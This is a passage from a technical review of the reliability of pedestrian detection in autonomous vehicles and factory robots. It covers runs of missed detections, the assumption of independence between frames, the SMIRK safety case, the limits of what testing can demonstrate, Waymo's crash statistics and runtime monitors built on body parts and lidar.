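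### How long a miss has to last

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues argue that losing an object for a long time can matter more than the average error. They connected driving software to a simulator and made objects disappear from the software's view at random. They could set both the share of time an object was missing and the average length of the gaps, up to ten seconds. The usual accuracy scores reflect only the share of time.

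Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, build the length of a miss into the safety calculation. They start with a driving situation and work out which sequences of misses would lead to a crash, which they call a hazardous misperception pattern. The crash rate for that situation is then a product of three probabilities:

Crash rate = P(situation) × P(pattern, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)

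In the example, a car approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h in a town. The detector, again PointPillars, processes ten frames a second and feeds a tracker that drops the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses. Until then, the approaching car keeps braking.

Once the tracker has dropped the stopped car, the approaching car treats the road as clear and may speed up. Using physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that the worst moment for this interruption to begin is when the stopped car is 19.65 metres ahead. An interruption of 0.48 seconds is then enough to cause a crash, even if the car afterwards brakes as hard as it can. According to a calculation that is not in the paper, the car has slowed to about 29 km/h when the interruption begins, but is back up to 34 km/h when it ends. About 15.5 metres are then left, and emergency braking needs almost all of that distance.

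At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is five frames. Nine misses lose the track and five more lead to the crash, so the pattern needs at least 14 misses. The approach lasts up to 55 frames. If *p* is the chance of missing the stopped car in one frame and the frames are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses is

P(pattern) = Σ C(55, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 14 to 55

where C(55, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 55 frames are misses. This counts any 14 misses, even scattered ones that would never make the tracker drop the car, so it overstates the danger.

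To estimate *p*, the team tested the detector on KITTI images with a car ahead, separating crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 metres) from the rest. It then added a margin for the limited number of images:

| Scenes | Images | Measured miss rate | Miss rate with margin | Probability of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not crowded | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.0000115 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.00206 |

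After weighting the two kinds of scene by how common they are, the probability of the pattern is about one in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes account for nearly 90% of that probability, although they make up only about 4% of the data and the detector's measured miss rate was lower in them. They dominate because the team had only 67 images of them and so had to allow for a true miss rate of 11%. At the measured 4.5%, the same formula would give a probability of about one in 10 million for crowded scenes, some 20,000 times lower than at 11% (the team did not calculate this figure). More images of crowded streets might therefore do more for the safety argument than a better detector.

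The team assumed that the car meets a stopped car every 500 metres and that every occurrence of the pattern ends in a crash. This gives an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, that is about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in 126 hours. The true rate could be far lower, since several of the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. But the limit is far above one crash in 100,000 hours, and it covers only one situation.

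Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reuse the stopped-car example for a camera detector, with the same nine misses and five more. But they calculate with a single-frame miss rate of about 0.23 and assume that every miss ends in a crash. Their limit of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame works out at about 18 crashes an hour. No working car would crash that often, so a limit this loose is of little use in deciding whether the detector is safe enough.

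Developers could define patterns for pedestrians in the same way, but some would be much shorter. For a car at 50 km/h, the pattern is a single missed frame if a person steps out 15 metres ahead, but more than 40 missed frames if the person is standing 80 metres ahead. A tracker that drops an object only after nine misses does not help with the person who steps out, because it has not yet started to track them.

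### Nine frames in a factory

Kurzidem and colleagues faced the same problem with their robot arm. They required performance level b, which they express as fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. With a miss rate of 0.2518, their detector could not meet this from single frames. They therefore proposed combining several, so that the system fails only if the detector misses the person in all of them. They looked for the number of frames *n* that satisfies

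0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵

The answer is nine, provided the frames are statistically independent.

Even with that condition, the comparison is wrong because its units do not match. The left side is the probability of missing a person in one group of nine frames, while the limit on the right is a number of failures per hour. The system examines many groups in an hour and can fail on each one. The white paper does not give the frame rate or say how often workers are near the arm, so the arithmetic below, which is not from the white paper, assumes ten frames a second and a person who is always present.

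An hour then contains 36,000 frames, or 4,000 groups of nine:

4,000 × 0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.016 missed groups per hour

This is one failure in about 60 hours, or 1,600 times the limit. To stay below 10⁻⁵ an hour, the groups have to be 15 frames long:

2,400 × 0.2518¹⁵ ≈ 0.0000025 missed groups per hour

If the system instead checked the latest frames after every new image, it would have more chances to fail and would need 16.

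Fifteen frames take 1.5 seconds. At the team's assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, a worker covers 2.4 metres in that time, compared with 1.4 metres during nine frames. The worker also keeps moving while the robot arm stops. If stopping takes half a second, the system has to start looking for people at least 3.2 metres away, plus the usual allowance for a worker's outstretched arm. The extra frames therefore require more floor space, which the factory hoped to save by replacing fences with cameras.

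Assuming that someone is always present is pessimistic, but even if a worker were near the arm for only three minutes an hour, the failure rate with nine frames would be about 80 times the limit. Nine frames would be enough only if people were present for no more than about two seconds an hour.

The test set was also deliberately difficult, so the detector probably misses far fewer than 25% of workers on an ordinary day. At a miss rate of 5%, seven independent frames would meet the limit. But it is least plausible in the hard cases that misses in different frames are independent.

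### The cost in ghosts

Under the nine-frame rule, a single detection stops the arm. This is why the probability of a miss is so small, but it also means that every false detection stops the arm.

A system can filter out brief false alarms by requiring several detections, but it then needs a better detector. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the example of a camera system that warns pilots taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, and the safety assessment allows the detector to miss a sign in 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.

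The system collects 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six, so it misses the sign if the detector misses it in seven or more. Pai uses the same kind of formula as Salay and colleagues, with 12 frames instead of 55 and seven misses instead of 14. The system just meets the target if the detector misses the sign in 12.4% of images. Pai rounds this down and requires a per-image miss rate of at most 10%, at which the system would miss about 0.5 signs in 10,000.

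The factory detector, with its 25% miss rate, would fail to confirm about 1.5% of people under this rule, even if all 12 frames were independent (again, not a figure from either paper). When one detection was enough, nine frames reduced the share missed to four in a million.

### When one miss leads to the next

All of these calculations multiply the probabilities of misses in successive frames, which is correct only if the frames are independent, and video frames rarely are.

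Salay and colleagues explain that whether errors are independent from one frame to the next depends on their cause. Rain can disturb each frame separately, so treating the resulting errors as independent may be reasonable. But if a car's surface reflects laser light in an unusual way, the problem will still be there in the next frame. They accept independence for typical cars but say it does not hold for unusual ones, which the detector is likely to keep missing after the first miss.

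The table shows how much this matters for the robot arm, using a small calculation that is not in any of these papers. Each cell gives the chance that the detector misses a person in every frame, under one of three assumptions. In all three, the detector misses 25% of people in any single frame. The first assumption is that its misses are independent. The second is that after missing a person in one frame, it has an 80% chance of missing them in the next, so each run of misses lasts half a second on average. The third is that it never detects one person in 1,000 because of their pose or clothing, and that its misses of everyone else are independent.

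| Frames | Distance walked | Independent misses | Misses lasting half a second | One person in 1,000 invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 m | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 9 | 1.4 m | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 15 | 2.4 m | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 90 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 | 4.8 m | Less than 1 in 10¹⁷ | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 1,000 |

If misses last half a second on average, nine frames reduce the chance of missing a person only from 25% to 4%. Waiting longer still helps, but by the time the risk is small, the worker has probably reached the arm. If one person in 1,000 is invisible to the detector, no number of frames brings the risk below one in 1,000. With ten workers approaching the arm every hour, there would be 0.01 failures an hour, which is 1,000 times the limit. To meet the limit, no more than one approaching worker in a million could be invisible.

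Kurzidem and colleagues are open about this problem, and their own examples of systematic errors, such as the person tying a shoe, rule out the assumption behind the nine-frame result. They treat the calculation as one step in an unfinished development process and plan to add other safeguards in the next round.

Pai also acknowledges that the aircraft's camera images are correlated, so the condition for the formula is not met. Pai argues that engineers can still use the formula to set the requirements, as long as they then test the system on realistic sequences of images. This argument is sound only if they test whether the system confirms whole signs, as one of Pai's requirements specifies. Suppose one sign in ten is faded, and the detector misses it in every image but never misses the others. The detector meets the requirement to miss at most 10% of images, but the system fails to warn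 about 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target.

Assuming independence can also cause errors while a car is driving. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a dark, distant car that a tracker had followed for some time, with an estimated 99.9% chance that it existed. The detector then missed it for three frames. The estimated chance that the car is still there falls to 11% if the tracker treats misses as independent, with a 5% chance of a miss in each frame, but only to 87.5% if it models misses as persistent.

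The detector found the car again in the next frame. A tracker that had dropped the car might have treated it as a new object and lost its history. Uber's software did something similar in Tempe each time the pedestrian's label changed. Motro and Ghosh changed a tracker to allow for persistent misses and false detections, and it performed notably better with all three detectors they tried.

### How much evidence a frame provides

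Correlated frames also make a measured error rate less certain than it looks. A hundred consecutive images of one worker contain much less information than one image each of a hundred workers.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured the size of this effect. They studied false detections of cars in lidar data, not missed people, but the statistical problem is the same. They chose settings that kept false detections within a limit under one set of conditions, such as clear weather, then tested whether the limit still held under another, such as rain. They made 240 such comparisons across different settings, limits and ways of dividing the data.

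Patel and Jung got a clear answer in 168 of their 240 comparisons when they counted every frame as a separate piece of evidence, but in only five when they counted each continuous recording once. One of their two datasets had 6,019 frames from only 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each. They conclude that the recording is the right unit unless someone can show that the frames are independent.

Counting each recording as one sample is cautious, since a 20-second drive contains more information than a single frame. But the usual practice of counting frames overstates the evidence, which is the more dangerous error. The factory's 7,532 labels come from 2,520 frames, so the miss rate of 0.2518 is probably much less precise than four decimal places would imply.

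A single miss rate can also hide groups that the detector misses unusually often, such as children. In *CUBICS* (2026), Herd, Kelly and Trapp keep a separate failure probability for each situation and update it with evidence from operation. When they tried this with a camera detector on a large set of street images, they found weak spots that an overall rate had hidden and situations with too little data to judge.

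## What can testing before deployment prove?

Testing can quickly expose a bad detector and can show that a detector meets stated limits on the test cases. Proving that a detector will hardly ever fail on the road is much harder, because rare failures show up only in enormous amounts of testing. The emergency brake SMIRK is a good example of what careful testing can achieve, because its developers published the whole safety case with the code, data and results.

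### The method behind SMIRK's safety case

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Developers who use it build a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Turn these into measurable requirements for the trained model.
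3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it on images that the developers have set aside.
5. Test it again on images that played no part in development.
6. Install it in the system and test the two together.

Each stage ends with a written argument that connects the evidence to a claim, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a test fails. The method requires 34 items of evidence and argument. Borg and colleagues found that this produced a large safety case even for a very simple system.

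AMLAS does not set an acceptable level of risk. Hawkins and colleagues treat that level as an input that must come from regulations or experts in the field. A developer can therefore complete all six stages with a limit on missed detections that nobody has justified.

### Conditions, hazards and limits

The team chose ideal conditions so that it could finish a complete safety case. It limited SMIRK to a rural road with at most one upright pedestrian and assumed an overhead sun, clean sensors and open green fields. The pedestrian either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

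The hazard analysis found two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the car may kill them, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes when there is no pedestrian, the result can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The limits fit this analysis, since they are much stricter for false positives than for misses.

The table gives the main limits and the results of the final test. The figures in the last column include the effect of a filter that rejects detections unlike the training images.

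| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but the last row is doubtful. The written requirement allows up to 1% of the five-frame sequences to fail, while they apply a limit of 3% in the results. With the filter, SMIRK meets only the 3% limit.

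The first row is also misleading, because the team divided the correct detections by all the images, including those with no pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96.3%. The detector alone found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that contained one, and the detector with the filter did so in 98%.

### Where the 7% came from

The 93% limit comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team checked that its detector could reach it. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers inspired the 7% limit. Both limits reflect what seemed feasible, and the team did not derive either from an acceptable number of accidents.

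Salay and colleagues find the same gap in other safety cases. They cite a template with the claims that the whole vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template contains no argument showing how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

On its own, a 7% limit could permit very different amounts of danger. A detector could meet it by missing each pedestrian in a few scattered frames, which would hardly delay braking, or by never detecting 7% of pedestrians at all. The five-frame rule excludes the second detector, but it would still allow about one pedestrian in 100 to never be detected, or three in 100 under the limit the team used in its tests.

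That limit is far looser than the one failure in two million encounters in the earlier example of a car in a town. A looser limit may be defensible because SMIRK only backs up a human driver, but the team would need to estimate how often drivers fail to brake for a pedestrian, and the safety case doesn't include that estimate.

### Eight figures on one kind of road

All of SMIRK's pedestrians are computer-generated. The simulator provided eight figures: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Each figure appears in the same 616 scenarios, crossing the road from either side or moving along it, at different speeds, angles and distances from the car. The dataset also includes 100 recordings of spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, and totals about 185 gigabytes.

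The team trained the detector on three of the adults and used two others for its internal tests. The last adult, a woman in business clothes, was in the final test with the boy and the construction worker. Engineers who had not helped build the detector ran that test.

This separation is good practice, because a detector can do well on familiar figures without recognising new ones. But it also leaves only three people in the 208,884 images of the final test. The images come from about 1,850 recordings with a pedestrian and 40 with a shape, so the test reveals far less about people in general than the same number of unrelated images would.

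### Whom SMIRK missed

Without the filter, the detector missed a pedestrian within 80 metres in 210 images, and in 165 of those the pedestrian was within 50 metres. Among the 1,031 pedestrians partly cut off by the edge of the image, the number missed was also 165. These are probably the same misses, which would mean that everyone the detector missed within 50 metres was entering or leaving the camera's view. The miss rate was 0.18% overall but 16% for people partly cut off by the edge of the image, who include anyone near the car who steps into view from the side.

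With the filter, the detector missed the boy in 0.6% of images within 80 metres and in 24% of those further away. He accounted for nearly all the misses beyond 80 metres. Those misses don't count against SMIRK because they fall outside its operating conditions. Excluding them is reasonable, because a car at 70 km/h can stop in well under 80 metres on a dry road.

The filter increased the number of misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972, and all the extra misses were within 50 metres. Subtracting the published results for each group shows that about 92% of the extra misses were of the construction worker. The paper doesn't discuss this, but the likely reason is his work clothes, which none of the training figures wore.

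The team then tested the whole system in a simulated moving car. From the 2,430 possible combinations of figure, speed, distance, angle and starting point, they chose 25 that together covered every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23.

In the other two, the pedestrian started too close for the car to stop in time. One pedestrian was 15 metres ahead, and braking cut the car's speed from 40 to 11 km/h before the impact. The other ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. SMIRK did not brake for any of the shapes.

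### What the developers concede

Borg and colleagues say nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they have not systematically analysed how much of its safety case would apply to one. Nothing appears in the simulator unless someone adds it, so the detector had little exposure to the signs, animals and rubbish it would have to ignore on a real road. Every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature, and the team accepts that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. Some of the same researchers had earlier run very similar tests in two simulators, and the results differed considerably between the two.

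The companies involved were also reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the team removed most of the record of who did what. The team accepts that this weakens the work.

Borg and colleagues still argue that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's narrow conditions. It is good evidence that the detector meets most of its limits for three simulated people, but it cannot show how often the system would hit someone.

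### Three divided by the testing time

For example, SMIRK's 25 successful braking tests support, at 95% confidence, only the claim that it fails in less than about 11% of such situations. A system that fails in a proportion *q* of situations has a (1 − *q*)²⁵ chance of passing 25 independent tests, which is about 5% when *q* is 11%.

The same reasoning works for hours of driving. If failures occur at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

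P(no failures) = e^(−λ*T*)

Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence:

λ = ln(20) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁵ an hour | 300,000 |
| Below 10⁻⁷ an hour | 30 million |
| Below 10⁻⁸ an hour | 300 million |

Thirty million hours is about 3,400 years of continuous driving. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

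In a classic 1993 paper, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing cannot measure the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. Combining several separately written programs does not solve the problem, because engineers would first have to prove that the programs fail independently, which would itself take too much testing.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). With human drivers, the United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

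### Ways to learn more from each test

Most driving is uneventful, so one option is to test only the dangerous situations. To show that a car fails in fewer than one in two million encounters with pedestrians, a developer needs about six million encounters without a failure. That would take three million hours on the road at two encounters an hour, but 100 computers could simulate them in about a week at ten seconds each.

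The result applies to the road only if the simulated encounters resemble real ones. Different kinds of encounters have to appear in the same proportions as on the road, because a car may detect adults well in daylight but children poorly at dusk. The simulated images also have to cause the same mistakes as real images, which is hard to check for failures that occur once in two million encounters. Scenario testing therefore requires less driving, but it adds assumptions that need evidence.

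Simulation results are most convincing when the software performs badly. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic traffic to estimate how often driving software crashes. In about 6,000 test runs, which took 936 hours, the open-source program Autoware Universe crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles. That is about 2,000 times the paper's figure for an average human driver, so small errors in the simulation would not change the conclusion that the software crashes more often. But the simulator gave the software the true positions of everything around it, so the test did not cover what happens when a detector misses someone.

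A third approach, Bayesian statistics, combines the test results with earlier evidence, such as design reviews or the record of a previous version. In an invented example, engineers are 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million hours, and think there is a 10% chance that the rate is once in 100,000 hours. After 300,000 hours without a failure, they can be over 99% sure of the lower rate. They would need 100 times as many hours under the 3/*T* rule.

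But this works only because the two possible rates are so far apart. If the worse possibility were one failure in five million hours, the engineers would still be about 90% sure after the same test. The method helps when strong earlier evidence rules out the intermediate rates. Without that evidence, most of the confidence comes from an assumption rather than the test.

### What a fixed set of test images misses

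Detector tests usually reuse one collection of images, but road conditions can come to differ from those in the images. Testing SMIRK on its existing images would not measure how well it detects people in low winter sun or through a dirty lens. Even a change as small as new clothing can affect detection, as the tests with reflective strips showed.

Some kinds of people are so rare that a test set may not include any of them. If one pedestrian in 10,000 belongs to a group that the detector cannot recognise, a random sample of 10,000 different pedestrians has a 37% chance of including none of them. Developers can search for unusual cases only if they think of them first.

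Labelling mistakes can also hide misses. Suppose 1,000 people appear in a test set and the labellers overlook 20 of them. If the detector misses ten of the labelled people, its measured miss rate is about 1%. If it also misses ten of the overlooked people, its true miss rate is 2%. This overlap is likely because small or partly hidden people are hard for both labellers and detectors to spot. SMIRK largely avoids this problem because its simulator records where each figure is, but a collection of real photographs cannot do the same.

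Finally, a test result applies only to the version of the software tested. Retraining can change any of the roughly 7.5 million internal numbers in SMIRK's detector, so an update that helps it find children may make it worse at finding other people. Developers can rerun the old tests, but the more often they use the results to improve the detector, the less independent those tests become. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours starts again with each update.

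### The record of Waymo's robotaxis

Once a system is in service, its crash record provides evidence that no test could. The largest record comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's *Waymo Safety Impact* page.

Waymo counts seven crashes in that distance in which a pedestrian was injured and estimates that human drivers would have had 93, a reduction of 93%. Seven is a small count, so the true average is uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 14.4 crashes, which corresponds to a reduction of between 84% and 97% if the figure of 93 is exact. An earlier Waymo analysis of the first 56.7 million miles found a reduction of 92%.

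The expected number, 93, is based on police-reported crashes and mileage in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the places where its taxis drive most. It also adjusts for injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which it estimates at 32% of the total. Without that adjustment, the expected number would be about 63 and the reduction would still be large, at 89%.

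Other limitations are harder to correct. The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the taxis drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. The results may not hold on country roads.

Waymo's taxis have also driven too few miles to compare deaths, so the company does not report deaths separately. The taxis have now driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure assumes a fleet with no deaths.

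Waymo combines the results of all its software versions, which gives it more data, but some of that data describes software it no longer uses. For injuries, it could collect enough data on a new version alone fairly quickly. The benchmark is about one pedestrian injury crash per 2.9 million miles, so by the 3/*T* rule, about 9 million miles without one would show at 95% confidence that the version did better. Waymo says its taxis drive millions of miles a week, but it could collect this evidence only after putting the new version on the road.

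### Independent checks

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for IIHS. They started with the crash reports that companies must send to the US government and removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes. Of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they judged that a person would normally have reported only 22% to the police.

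Waymo's taxis had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the 82% that Waymo now reports. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

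Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The study is not fully independent, because the reinsurer Swiss Re worked on it with Waymo.

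IIHS does not give a separate result for pedestrians, so the 93% reduction still relies on Waymo's analysis. Outsiders can check it because Waymo publishes the mileage and identifies each crash report it counts.

Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so even their overall crash rates are unknown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. This method doesn't need mileage, so it can include every company that reports crashes, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

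### Why a good crash record says little about the detector

Waymo's crash record puts an upper limit on the harm its detectors cause. Even if missed detections had caused every pedestrian injury crash, the rate would be only about one such crash per 19 million miles at the upper end of the confidence interval. The record can't be used to limit how often the detectors miss people, because another sensor may find the person, or the detector may find them a moment later, while the car still has time to stop.

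If the taxis averaged 15 miles an hour and had to brake for a pedestrian twice an hour, they would have had about 36 million such encounters, with one injury crash in every five million. This record would fit a camera that missed one person in 1,000 if the other safeguards failed in one of every 5,000 of those misses, or a camera that missed one person in ten if they failed in only one of every 500,000.

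Crashes also have many causes besides failed detection. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* estimated that perceiving better and never being incapacitated, for example by alcohol, would prevent only about a third of crashes. Preventing the rest would depend on how the car drives, including how fast. A car with a mediocre detector could therefore have a better safety record than one with an excellent detector if it drives more cautiously.

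The same detector could do much worse in a vehicle that drives faster or has fewer sensors. To judge the detector separately from the vehicle, an investigator would need to know how often it missed a person whom another sensor found, and crash reports don't record that.

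## How can a system check its detections against a second source?

When a detector misses a person, it outputs no bounding box or confidence score for them, just as if nobody were there. Evidence of the person has to come from another source, such as a different model, another sensor or an earlier image. A runtime monitor checks the detector during operation and raises an alarm when its output may be wrong. Some monitors do this by looking for disagreements between the output and a second source.

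A second source is useful even if it is no better than the detector, as long as it finds some of the people the detector misses and does not cause so many false alarms that the machine becomes unusable.

### A leg that belongs to nobody

The San Francisco taxi's software briefly detected the trapped woman's legs but did not use that information. Schwaiger and colleagues built a monitor that uses this kind of evidence, on the principle that a leg in the image should belong to a person. They reasoned that parts of the body are sometimes easier to recognise than the whole. For example, a detector may miss someone bent double behind a box even though one of their hands is clearly visible.

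The monitor needs two sets of boxes for each image. A person detector marks whole people, and a part detector marks heads, torsos, hands, feet, and the upper and lower halves of arms and legs. The monitor then calculates how much of each part lies inside each person's box. It reports a possible miss if there is a part for which, with every detected person,

area(part ∩ person) < α × area(part)

It reports a possible ghost if, for some detected person, the same is true of every part. Each rule has its own value of the fraction α, between 0 and 1. The usual overlap measure, IoU, would not work here because a hand takes up so little of a person's box that the IoU would be close to zero even if the hand were entirely inside the box.

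The rule for misses can fail in crowds. Suppose the detector finds a father but misses the child walking in front of him. The child's head lies inside the father's box, so the monitor counts it as the father's and raises no alarm.

The team compared three versions. The first used a second person detector, trained separately, in place of the part detector. The second used a separate part detector, and the third used a single network to detect both people and parts. The team built each version with three detector designs and tested them on 11,691 images from COCO and 2,971 from Pascal VOC, two standard collections of everyday photographs. The tests left out anyone whose box was smaller than 2,247 pixels (about 30 by 75), because the training images included no one smaller.

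This table shows how many COCO images each version flagged correctly, meaning that the detector had missed at least one person in the image. The brackets show the number of false alarms, which are flagged images in which the detector had missed nobody.

| Design | Second person detector | Separate part detector | One network for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 373 of 3,885 (55) | 1,698 of 3,885 (495) | 1,982 of 3,834 (355) |
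| YOLOX | 646 of 3,221 (110) | 1,283 of 3,221 (228) | 1,422 of 3,165 (274) |
| Cascade R-CNN | 132 of 3,903 (20) | 1,651 of 3,903 (440) | 2,069 of 3,975 (475) |

The second person detector flagged only 3% to 20% of the images with a missed person, presumably because it was trained for the same task on the same photographs and tended to miss the same people. The separate part detector flagged 40% to 44%, and the single network 45% to 52%. Results on Pascal VOC were similar.

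Part of the part detector's advantage may come from raising alarms more readily. With FCOS, replacing the second person detector with a part detector multiplied correct alarms by nearly five but false alarms by nine. The second person detector might also have flagged more images with a lower confidence threshold. With YOLOX, however, correct and false alarms both roughly doubled. Lowering a threshold usually increases false alarms faster than correct ones, so the part detector seems to have supplied new evidence with YOLOX.

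The 495 false alarms came from 7,806 images without a miss, a rate of about 6%, though some may have been people whom the labellers overlooked. At ten frames a second, that rate would produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour. A vehicle could not brake for every alarm, so it would at least have to wait until the same alarm appeared in several frames.

### What "up to nine times" means

According to the paper's abstract, using body parts reduces the number of missed people by a factor of up to nine. This factor compares the scores of two monitors on a stricter test, in which a monitor had to show where each missed person was. It does not mean that only one missed person in nine remains. The score is the number of missed people the monitor located minus the number of ghost parts, which are reported body parts that belong to nobody. With a separate part detector, the score was up to nine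 times as high as with a second person detector on COCO, and up to five times as high on Pascal VOC.

In an invented example, a detector misses 2,500 people. One monitor locates 100 of them and creates 20 ghost parts, for a balance of 80 (100 minus 20). Another locates 900 and creates 180 ghost parts, for a balance of 720. The second monitor's balance is nine times as high, but it still fails to locate 1,600 of the people the detector missed.

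The monitor was poor at detecting ghosts. With FCOS and a separate body-part detector, it flagged only 304 of the 1,478 COCO images that contained one. One likely reason it missed so many is that a figure on a poster also has a head and arms, and a badly placed box around a real person still contains some of their body. It also wrongly flagged 117 images without ghosts, and deleting every suspected ghost would have removed almost as many real people as ghosts. Training one network to detect both people and body parts helped more, cutting the number of images with ghosts by up to half before the monitor checked anything.

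These results are from 2023 and use detector designs from 2018 to 2021. The detectors missed at least one person in 27% to 34% of the COCO images, so the monitor had many misses to find. A better detector would miss fewer people, but the people it missed might also have hands and feet that are hard to recognise. Newer monitors look for signs of failure inside the network instead. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares a detector's internal signals with those of a general-purpose vision model, and *TRIM* (2026) tracks a lidar detector's internal activity from frame to frame. Neither uses body parts, so they don't show how well the 2023 method would work with a current detector.

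### Checking that the road is empty

Lidar can show that something is in the road even if no software recognises it. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) describes a lidar-based monitor simple enough to run on the modest processors that carmakers can certify for safety functions. The monitor divides a 100 by 100 metre area around the car into squares half a metre wide. Each laser reflection from an obstacle raises the estimated probability that its square is occupied. The monitor ignores reflections from the ground and from things the car can pass under.

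The monitor then compares the squares with the objects reported by the car's main system. If a square has a probability above 0.8 and no reported object covers it, the main system may have missed something. If a reported object covers no square with a probability of at least 0.8, it may be a false detection. On average, these checks took 12 milliseconds on a fast processor and 18 on a slower one of the kind that could be certified.

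A second check predicts where each object should be from its speed and direction, and raises an alarm if the object appears to jump or accelerate impossibly fast. This can detect some errors in the reported position or speed, but not a person who was never reported, because there is no path to check.

Buerkle's team tested the monitor by adding position and speed errors to correct lists of objects, mostly from a simulator. The team did not test it on missed people in this study, but the position errors test the lidar rules indirectly, since a misplaced object is like a false detection in one spot and a missed object in another. In a simulated street with pedestrians, the lidar check found over 90% of constant position errors of 0.7 metres or more. At a simulated junction and on real recordings, its detection rate levelled off at about 90% because other objects blocked the lidar's view. A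 camera on the same roof would have much the same view, so adding one would not reveal a child behind a parked van.

The monitor may still detect a person in an unusual pose or a fire suit, as long as the laser light comes back. But it can't tell a person from a dustbin. If the main system reported only people and vehicles, every wall and bush would look like a missed detection, so the monitor would need a map or some other way to account for them. Software that removes the ground from the lidar data might also remove a person lying flat.

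### Two networks and a safety zone

The Connected Dependability Cage, developed at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, compares the outputs of two neural networks, one using a camera and the other lidar. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) explain in *Connected Dependability Cage* that comparing everything the networks detect would cause constant alarms over distant objects that do not matter. The monitor therefore checks only a safety zone around the car, whose size and shape depend on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. Inside the zone, the two networks have to agree on each object's type, distance and size. If they differ by more than limits derived from a hazard analysis, the car makes an emergency stop.

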